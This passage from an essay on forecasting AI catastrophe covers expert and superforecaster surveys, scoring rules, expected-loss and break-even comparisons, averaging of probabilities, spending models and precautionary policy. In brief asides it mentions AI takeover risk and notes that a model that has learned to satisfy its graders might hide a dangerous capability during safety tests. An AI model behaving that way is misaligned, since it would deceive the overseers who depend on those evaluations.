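The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had also expected faster progress in green technology, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. So the experts may have expected technology in general to move fast, which happened to be right for AI.

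Superforecasters may have given extinction a low probability because they expected AI to advance slowly, in which case the test scores are a reason to raise it. But if they doubted that even very advanced AI would kill everyone, the scores are little reason to change their estimate.

The tournament also supported pooling forecasts. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beat five sixths of the field. But individuals did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, and even the pooled forecasts failed to beat the second rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules, but the rules would not help predict a sudden break with the past.

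### A newer panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Superforecasters were no longer less worried than experts on this question. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes.

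LEAP also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or outperform the best people at mental and physical work.

| By | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
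|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, experts attributed about two thirds of all such catastrophic risk to AI, compared with 30 percent in the slow one. They also saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid.

To get a single estimate from the table, a forecaster has to weigh the scenarios. At even odds, and ignoring anything in between, the risk by 2100 would be about (0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 6%. If rapid progress has only a one in four chance, the risk would be 4%. An earlier round of LEAP asked forecasters what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. The result for rapid progress, 23%, looked like the probability of that scenario, but someone certain that progress would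 be moderate would still have answered 20% if they expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

LEAP's figures for 2030 are much lower than the Delphi study's, mostly because LEAP's threshold was a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's was one million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, though. LEAP's forecasters also estimated the chance that AI of any kind would cause a smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2031, and they put it at no more than one in four. The Delphi experts gave nearly as high a chance to an event that met their own threshold, counting only dangerous capabilities.

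One reason may be that Delphi counted harms to rights and democracy. Another is that LEAP reported medians, while Delphi reported averages, which a few very worried experts can raise a lot. If nine people say 1 percent and a tenth says 50 percent, the median is 1 percent and the average is 5.9 percent.

### Surveys of researchers and individual warnings

For some time the most quoted figure on extinction came from a survey that the research group AI Impacts published in January 2024. It covered 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences or in journals. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 percent or more. Journalists reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, leaving out that the question also covered loss of power.

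Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part because some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that it left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 people invited responded, and they may have been more worried than those who did not.

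Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. The survey is decent evidence that they do. It is much weaker evidence that the risk is 5 percent, because being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. The survey also predates most of the events in this story, so by late 2026 it is mainly of historical interest.

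Since then, some of the most prominent estimates have come from individuals. Forbes Australia (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent.

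The two statements cover different outcomes, since people could survive a takeover, and different periods, three years and ten. Christiano's also contains no number, so one listener may take "high risk" to mean 10 percent and another 60 percent. Both men are far more worried than LEAP's median expert, who put the chance of a less deadly catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent, even with rapid progress.

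They may know things that most forecasters don't, since Hubinger works with models that the public hasn't seen. But we hear from people like them because they are alarmed. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 0.1 percent has little reason to announce it and wouldn't get much coverage. It makes sense to treat each statement as one informed opinion and ask for the reasons behind it, rather than average the few numbers that become famous.

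### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

We trust weather forecasters partly because we can check them. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the days given a 10 percent chance of rain, it rains on about one in ten. For a single forecast, a common measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Superforecasters gave a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad a 2.3 percent chance, so they scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts scored 0.84 on the same question. One bad score could be bad luck, so judging forecasters fairly requires many questions.

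Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If people are still here in 2100, the lowest forecast will have the best score, whether or not it was reasonable. Survival would also be weak evidence of who was right. The superforecasters put the chance of AI not causing extinction at 99.62 percent, and the experts put it at 97 percent. If someone started out thinking the two views equally likely, seeing humanity survive the century would raise their confidence in the superforecasters' view only from 50 to 50.7 percent.

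One way around this would be to trust the long-term forecasts of people who do well on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with the tournament and found no significant link between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimate of any long-term risk. Short-term and long-term forecasting may require different skills, or 38 questions may be too few to reveal a connection, especially as only some of them were about AI. For now, a good short-term record justifies taking someone's method seriously, but not preferring an estimate of 0.38 percent to one of 3 percent.

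A better approach is to record forecasts of events in the next few years to which the worried and the unworried assign different probabilities. The wording has to be exact. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median answer was a 50 percent chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This seemed to fit the question, but it didn't count because the models had already been released.

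## How to compare a visible harm with a latent one

Forecasters can compare two harms by their expected losses, multiplying the estimated size of each harm by its estimated probability. In an invented example, Harm A is visible, like AI-assisted fraud, and costs $20 billion a year for ten years. Harm B is latent. It has a 1 percent chance of happening during the same ten years and would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year.

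expected loss from A = $20 billion × 10 = $200 billion

expected loss from B = 1% × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

B is five times as large, although it will probably never happen.

### The break-even probability

The weakest number here is the 1 percent. Instead of defending it, a forecaster can ask how likely B would have to be for the two harms to be equal:

p × $100 trillion = $200 billion, so p = 0.2%

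B is the larger harm if its probability is above 1 in 500. Two people who put that probability at 1 percent and 5 percent can therefore agree that B is larger without settling their disagreement.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends break-even analysis for decisions in which officials can't measure everything. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of an American rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The government expected the rule to cost at least $546 million, and on most assumptions the benefits it could price fell short of the costs by $200 million or more. It went ahead partly because of benefits it couldn't price, such as sparing parents the anguish of backing over their own child. With break-even analysis, people can debate whether those unpriced benefits are worth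 at least $200 million.

The method works only if the forecaster can put limits on B's probability. If that probability is between 0.5 and 5 percent, B is larger throughout the range. If it is between 0.01 and 1 percent, the break-even point falls inside the range, and we still need to find out whether the probability is above or below it. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, notes that some people think no such limits can be set for an AI catastrophe, because we know what might happen but can't say anything useful about how likely it is.

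In that case a policymaker could ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is called the maximin rule. The philosopher John Rawls thought this made most sense when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about what they might gain by taking the risk. AI seems not to meet the last condition, since it could cure diseases or make people much richer. Sunstein also points out that avoiding one worst case can be very expensive and can create new risks that are just as uncertain. The rule is therefore hard to apply to AI as a whole. It fits better for decisions where people would give up little, such as banning one dangerous use that has few benefits.

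### How to combine two probabilities

Suppose two equally credible groups of experts disagree about B, with one putting its probability at 1 percent and the other at 0.01 percent. A forecaster could take the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, or the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together:

arithmetic mean = (1% + 0.01%) ÷ 2 = 0.505%

geometric mean = √(1% × 0.01%) = 0.1%

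With the arithmetic mean, B's expected loss is $505 billion, more than twice A's. With the geometric mean it is $100 billion, half of A's. So the choice of average decides which harm is larger. (Forecasters usually take the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities, but this makes almost no difference when the numbers are so small.)

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for cases where one expert or model is roughly right and we don't know which. If each group is equally likely to be right, B's expected loss is equally likely to be $1 trillion or $10 billion. Those amounts average $505 billion, the same figure the arithmetic mean gives.

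Taking the geometric mean of the odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives a different one a 50 percent chance and the other two 25 percent each. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome about 32.5 percent, so the total is less than 100 percent. A forecaster can rescale the numbers, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anybody asked about the others.

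The case for the geometric mean is that the arithmetic mean barely changes when a low estimate gets even lower. If the sceptical group had said one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 0.505 to about 0.500 percent, while the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this sensitivity to low estimates as taking experts seriously when they give something a low probability. If the sceptics know something the others don't, we should want the average to reflect it.

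The geometric mean can also be better at combining separate pieces of evidence. *Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, describes two people who each see one of two coin tosses. One sees that the first toss was heads, and the other sees that the second was tails, so together they have enough information to be certain of the sequence. Combining their probabilities geometrically gives that certainty, but in this example the arithmetic mean gives the correct sequence only a one in three chance. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that the two people could more easily just tell each other what they saw.

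Which average to use also depends on which errors matter. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that the arithmetic mean goes naturally with the Brier score and the geometric mean with a logarithmic score. Forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent are nearly the same under the Brier score but very different under the logarithmic one. Expected loss depends on the plain difference between probabilities, which favours the arithmetic mean. Lowering B's probability from 1 to 0.1 percent removes $900 billion of expected loss, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 percent removes only $9 billion, although both are tenfold reductions.

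However, as with the Delphi study's averages, a few very high estimates can raise the arithmetic mean a lot. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that geometric averages had scored better than arithmetic ones on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. That is good evidence about ordinary forecasts, but weaker evidence about forecasts of a catastrophe, because nobody has been able to score those.

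The choice of average has already mattered for estimates of AI risk. *Dissolving AI Risk* combined many forecasts and used the geometric mean to give a headline risk of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Critics replied that it should have used the arithmetic mean, which was 9.7 percent.

For comparing expected losses I would use the arithmetic mean, because people who disagree about an AI takeover mostly disagree about which arguments are right, and usually already know the same evidence. But I would first leave out any forecast with no reasoning behind it. It also helps to calculate how much trust the worried group would need for B to be larger. If w is the chance that this group is right:

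w × 1% + (1 − w) × 0.01% = 0.2%, so w = 19%

Anyone who gives the worried group at least a one in five chance of being right should consider B the larger harm.

### Where the next dollar should go

The larger harm isn't always the better one to spend money on. Suppose $1 billion of better fraud detection would remove 5 percent of A, while the same money spent on B would lower its probability by a relative 0.5 percent, from 1 percent to 0.995 percent.

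saving on A = 5% × $200 billion = $10 billion

saving on B = 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion

The billion should go to A, even though B is five times as large. But the easiest measures usually come first, so a latent harm like B can deserve most of a large budget even if it deserves none of a small one. If each further billion removes 5 percent of what is left of A, the second saves $9.5 billion and the fifteenth saves only $4.9 billion. By then it is better to start on B. If each billion spent on B removes 0.5 percent of the remaining risk, a government with $5 billion should spend all of it on A, while one with $50 billion should spend about $17 billion on A and $33 billion on B.

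People who choose between causes often split this calculation into three parts. Importance is how large the harm is. Neglectedness is how little others already spend on it, measured by the percentage by which an extra $1 billion would raise total spending. Tractability is how much of the harm goes away when spending rises by a given percentage. The table applies this to A and B, assuming the world already spends $10 billion on A and $1 billion on B.

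| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: expected loss | $200 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Neglectedness: increase in spending from another $1 billion | 10% | 100% |
| Tractability: share of the harm removed by each 1% increase in spending | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Saving from another $1 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The last row is the product of the three above it. For A, a 10 percent increase in spending removes 10 × 0.5 = 5 percent of $200 billion. B is more important and more neglected, but it is a hundred times less tractable, so its product is lower. If researchers found a method for reducing B that worked twice as well, the two products would be equal. Someone who argues only that a harm is huge and ignored leaves out tractability, which is often the factor we know least about.

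Spending on prevention should also stay below the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result about computer security to AI agents. Under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37 percent of the expected loss from a weakness on protecting against it, and often much less, because the last bit of protection costs the most. If the same limit applied here, it would be $74 billion for A and $370 billion for B. These are only rough ceilings, because protection against B may not follow the same pattern.

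Some measures reduce both harms. If spending $1 billion on fixing flaws in widely used software removed 4 percent of A and 0.3 percent of B, it would save $8 billion on A and $3 billion on B. The total of $11 billion is more than the same money would save if spent on either harm alone, even though another measure would reduce A more. Other measures may reduce one harm but increase the other. Better control of AI, for example, could also help a dictator. In such cases, the increase has to be subtracted from the savings.

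### Rare extreme losses

The $100 trillion for harm B is an average. Suppose that B, if it happens, has a 90 percent chance of costing $10 trillion and a 10 percent chance of costing $910 trillion. The average is still $100 trillion, but 91 percent of the expected loss comes from the $910 trillion outcome, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A forecaster who left out that outcome as too far-fetched would cut B's expected loss from $1 trillion to $90 billion, and A would become the larger harm.

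The ranking of a visible harm against a latent one can depend on the worst outcomes, which are the part of the forecast with the least evidence. Reporting how much of an expected loss comes from those outcomes helps readers decide how far to trust the estimate.

Expected loss also counts every dollar equally, whoever loses it. Most people would rather lose $1,000 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000, because losing most of what you have hurts more than losing a little many times over. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of a person's income, so a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose income has halved. On that assumption, a loss that ruins people is worse than the same number of dollars lost in small amounts, so B's expected loss understates how bad B is.

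### Losses far in the future

Governments usually count a future loss for less than a present one, partly because money invested today will grow and partly because people may be richer later. The standard formula is:

present value = loss ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

A discount rate of 3 percent a year reduces a loss 50 years away to about 23 percent of its size. Suppose B could happen only 50 years from now, while A still runs for the next ten years. The table shows both expected losses at three discount rates.

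| Discount rate | Harm A | Harm B, 50 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $180 billion | $372 billion |
| 3% | $171 billion | $228 billion |
| 7% | $140 billion | $34 billion |

Guidance from 2003 told American agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. A 2023 revision made the main rate 2 percent, according to *Circular A-4* (2025). The White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Such a decision can remove most of the weight given to a long-term harm without any new evidence about the harm.

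Discounting future harms makes sense for money, but less for lives. At 3 percent a year, one death today counts for more than four deaths 50 years from now, and it is hard to see why someone's life should matter less because of when they live. But the discount rate makes little difference for the AI risks that people expect within ten years.

### Permanent losses

A permanent loss is worse than a temporary one partly because it adds up for longer. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss of $2 trillion a year has a present value of about $17 trillion if it lasts ten years and about $67 trillion if it lasts forever. A forecaster who stops counting after ten years will miss about three quarters of the permanent loss.

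Reversibility is harder to include in a calculation of expected loss. A government that underestimates the visible harm can find out and spend more next year, but if it underestimates the latent harm and that harm is permanent, finding out won't help. So if the two had the same expected loss, permanence would be a reason to deal with the latent harm first.

### Rights and who bears the harm

An expected loss in dollars doesn't account for whether anyone had a right not to suffer it. Sunstein asks us to imagine that people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. It would be absurd for a government to provide access and then charge them for it, because they have a legal right to access. The $200 may also be a poor measure of how much access improves their lives.

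Kimberlee Williams's case is similar. She spent six months in jail after a false face match. We could add up her lost wages, but repaying them all would not have given the state the right to jail her.

Sunstein nevertheless thinks officials can't avoid giving such things some value, because they have to decide one way or the other. The break-even method can help here too. Suppose A also puts 1,000 innocent people in jail. B's expected loss is $800 billion larger, so A would be worse only if we valued preventing each wrongful jailing at more than $800 million. If A jailed a million innocent people, the figure would be $800,000, and many of us would say A was worse. Someone who thinks no sum of money can justify jailing an innocent person would reject this calculation and stop the wrongful arrests first, whatever the totals were.

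The totals also don't show who loses the money. If everyone who bears A has half the average income, and a dollar matters four times as much to them, then A counts as $800 billion instead of $200 billion, and the break-even probability for B rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. If they have a quarter of the average income, and a dollar matters 16 times as much, A counts as $3.2 trillion and is larger than B. This weighting is one way to quantify Crawford and Calo's concern about disadvantaged groups, and it can change the ranking even if the forecasts stay the same.

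### How much Jones thinks we should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts with the $10 million value that American agencies assign to preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those it infected, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

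In his main case, he assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade. He also assumes that half of that risk is avoidable, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, and that people care only about their own lives, not those of future generations. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

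| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

In Jones's model, if the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, as in the third row, even the first dollar spent on reducing it would do less good than a dollar spent on ordinary things. This may seem odd, since that chance is still alarming.

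Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, such as a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. In about two thirds of the simulations it was best to spend at least 1 percent, which in the United States is more than $310 billion a year. In about a third it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure, but the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

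Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with a different method. They compare a future with risky advanced AI to one in which people give up part of their consumption every year to be certain that the AI is safe. Even with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low risk estimates, they find that this certainty would be worth at least 10 percent of consumption. They assume a 3 percent discount rate and, optimistically, that advanced AI would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year, so extinction would destroy an extremely rich future. Their figure is also for complete safety, which nobody offers.

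Jones's estimate is also weakest on how effective the spending would be. No one has measured how much of the risk a given amount of money would remove, so he had to choose a range. Even if his range is right, AI safety researchers might not be able to use $310 billion well next year. I think his model strongly supports spending much more than the present tiny amounts, but it gives little support for any particular share of GDP. If the next few billion dollars did little to reduce the risk, that would be a reason to stop well before 1 percent of GDP.

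Jones's argument doesn't depend on caring about people who haven't been born. Longtermists, who think improving the distant future is one of our most important duties, often argue that extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government can't accept. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

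### Whether tiny probabilities can justify anything

If a large enough loss can make up for a low probability, someone could justify almost anything by inventing such a loss. Suppose a stranger warns of harm C, which has a one in a trillion chance of happening but would cost a trillion trillion dollars. Its expected loss is $1 trillion, the same as B's. If we refuse to pay, the stranger can claim a larger loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

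One reply is that the probability should fall as the stranger adds zeros, because a claim that is easy to exaggerate becomes less believable as it gets bigger. Another is to consider only threats that meet some minimum standard of plausibility, a condition that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner attaches to his version of the precautionary principle. Neither reply gives an exact cut-off, but harm C would fail both tests because the stranger hasn't explained how it could happen.

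It also helps to put a limit on the loss. If we value each of the world's 8 billion lives at $10 million, the death of everyone alive would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. Because that number is finite, extinction doesn't automatically outweigh everything else. Its expected loss would equal A's if its probability were 1 in 400,000, and at any lower probability A's would be larger.

For AI, the objection would be decisive only if the probabilities were tiny or unsupported. Published estimates vary widely, but most are far above 1 in 400,000, and researchers have documented some of the early steps towards a loss of control. The objection is stronger against people who claim that their spending will lower the risk of extinction by a minute amount, because a one in a billion reduction is very hard to tell from no reduction or a small increase.

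### Whether speculative harms should compete with documented ones

Some people would exclude speculative risks from the comparison until there is better evidence for them. Thorstad, who is more moderate, notes that concern about existential risk from AI has already led to an international summit and a bill in California, and argues that this much concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. If the main argument is weaker than people thought, he says, working on poverty, global health, climate change or the immediate harms of AI becomes relatively more attractive.

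The example of A and B supports him on this. If his objections halved our estimate of B's probability, spending $1 billion on B would save $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion, while spending it on A would still save $10 billion. But B's expected loss would still be $500 billion. To conclude that B is the smaller harm, a sceptic has to be confident that its probability is below 0.2 percent, and finding gaps in the case for B is not enough for that.

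A better reason to favour documented harms is that we can check whether our efforts are working. If a bank spends money on fraud detection, it can see whether fraud falls. Someone who spends the same amount on preventing B may never find out whether it helped, and could go on paying for something useless for years. This is a reason to be cautious about the claimed 0.5 percent reduction in B's probability, but it doesn't suggest that B is unlikely.

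Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that people who dismiss a risk to humanity should face a heavier burden of proof than people who take it seriously. He and Connelly had already proposed a safety rule that worse dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities. He now adds an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas about the consequences of mistakes. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite mistake and let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing a risk to humanity would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously, so Price thinks that those who want to dismiss it need an exceptionally strong case.

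Price returns to the space shuttle Challenger as an example of people getting this backwards. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold, and recommended a delay. A NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" The company's managers then overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died. Price acknowledges that AI differs because the experts disagree, but he thinks the disagreement is a reason not to dismiss the risk. He also thinks Pascal's mugging doesn't apply, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

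Price is right about what deserves attention, but his argument holds only when the losses from taking a risk seriously are small compared with the losses from ignoring it, a limit he doesn't state. An emergency room can test everyone with chest pain, but it doesn't operate on all of them. Similarly, a much lower probability justifies studying an AI risk than halting a useful technology. A $100 million research programme on B would pay for itself if it lowered B's probability by one in a million. A $100 billion programme would have to lower it by one in a thousand, which is a tenth of the whole risk.

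## How to act before the evidence is complete

A policymaker who decides to spend money on a latent harm still has to decide when. Acting early may waste the money if the harm never comes or takes a form nobody planned for, but a policymaker who waits may fail because everyone already depends on the technology or the damage is permanent.

This is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes do less damage before someone corrects them. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

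The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". According to its 2026 edition, AI systems are improving quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting without enough evidence is also risky. Even good evidence may be about an old system. For example, Højmark and colleagues published their tests of OpenAI's o3 in July 2026, more than a year after the model's release.

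The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments have to choose their own response.

### Four possible responses

Precaution means restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. It makes most sense when the harm would be permanent. Restrictions can also do harm, but a precaution can be much milder than a ban. In the late 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites, which preserve cured meat, because they can form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often deadly form of food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how regulators compromised by making producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts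 of the chemicals.

Waiting for proof avoids spending money on imaginary dangers, and it lets lawmakers write rules for the technology people use. However, some harms can't be convincingly proven until they have happened. In 1898, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. The diseases take decades to appear, so workers were still falling ill from dust they had breathed in long before.

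A third option is to agree in advance on a warning sign and on what to do if it appears. The International AI Safety Report includes such "if-then" commitments among its practical approaches, according to a press release from the news agency AAP. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. People who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little of the company if the sign never appears.

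Companies have already acted on incomplete evidence. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But a commitment binds only the developers who make it, and BISI also reports that only 3 percent of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards. A company may also weaken its commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, and a model that has learned to produce whatever its graders reward may not show the warning sign during tests.

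Governments can also get better information by funding studies or requiring companies to share data. This usually costs much less than restricting a technology or suffering a disaster. But research can become an excuse for delay, and some questions, such as whether years of chatbot use make people lonelier, take longer to answer than policymakers can safely wait.

An example with invented figures shows when a trigger works better than acting at once. Suppose a harm has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost $200 billion. A government can prevent it for $10 billion now, or for $15 billion if it waits for a warning sign and then has to hurry. If no harm is coming, there is a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. The table shows the average cost of each policy.

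| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | $10 billion |
| Wait until the harm happens | $20 billion |
| Act on a sign that gives enough warning 50% of the time | $12.1 billion |
| Act on a sign that gives enough warning 80% of the time | $6.6 billion |

The last figure comes from adding the cost of correct alarms, false alarms and missed ones:

(8% × $15 billion) + (9% × $15 billion) + (2% × $200 billion) = $6.55 billion

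With these figures, waiting for the sign is better than acting now only if the sign gives enough warning at least 61 percent of the time. The warning can be too short because the sign appears too late or because the government responds too slowly. Staff training and agreed plans can help the government respond faster. If they raised the share of cases with enough warning from 50 to 80 percent, they would be worth up to about $3.5 billion, even though they prevent no harm by themselves.

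### What past warnings show about precaution

The best-known evidence for precaution comes from *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes by the European Environment Agency. The first, from 2001, has 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene, mad cow disease and the hole in the ozone layer (listed in Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*). In every case, governments did too little or acted too late despite early warnings.

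The volume cannot show whether early warnings are usually right, because all 14 of its cases were dangers that had turned out to be real. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable.

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume, published in 2013. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most from a handful of books and articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected danger did not exist.

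Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. About a third were real dangers. One of these was acid rain. Critics had said it posed little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research programme found that it had damaged spruce and fir forests at high altitude. In another third, scientists did not yet know enough to judge. Most of the rest were warnings that regulators had never acted on, or cases in which critics had looked at only one of several dangers.

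A critique published by Cambridge Network objects to this definition of a false alarm, which excludes many cases. A ban doesn't count as a false alarm if scientists are 60 percent confident that the product is harmless. The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism doesn't count either, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

The two studies fill only half of this table.

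| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulators acted in time** | Harm that never happened, so few people noticed | The four false alarms |
| **Regulators acted late or not at all** | The 14 cases in the first volume | Warnings that people have mostly forgotten |

To find out how often warnings are right, someone would have to list warnings before knowing how they turned out, and then follow all of them. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that critics who call a regulation a false alarm are often wrong or speaking too soon. This is still useful, because the critics had a strong incentive to choose their best examples.

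A trigger might have helped in one of the four real false alarms. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least 40 million people. President Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine, and the programme led to some deaths.

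The decision to vaccinate was defensible. Every previous new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, it was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7 percent, ignoring the vaccine's side effects.

But one of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this. By some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected the idea during a break, because many people might fall ill before the vaccine reached them. This worry was reasonable, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before massive outbreaks began. They could have asked how much it would cost to distribute the vaccine faster, since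 faster distribution might have made waiting safe.

Unlike most of these cases, AI has many uses. A regulator can ban asbestos and builders can use something else, but a limit on general-purpose AI may affect medical research as well as weapons. So precaution, like the maximin rule, suits particular dangerous uses better than AI as a whole.

### How existing uses shaped Europe's AI law

When lawmakers act early, they naturally write laws to cover what they can already see. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed the AI Act. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. It also set strict rules for a list of "high-risk" uses, such as identifying people by their faces, marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan.

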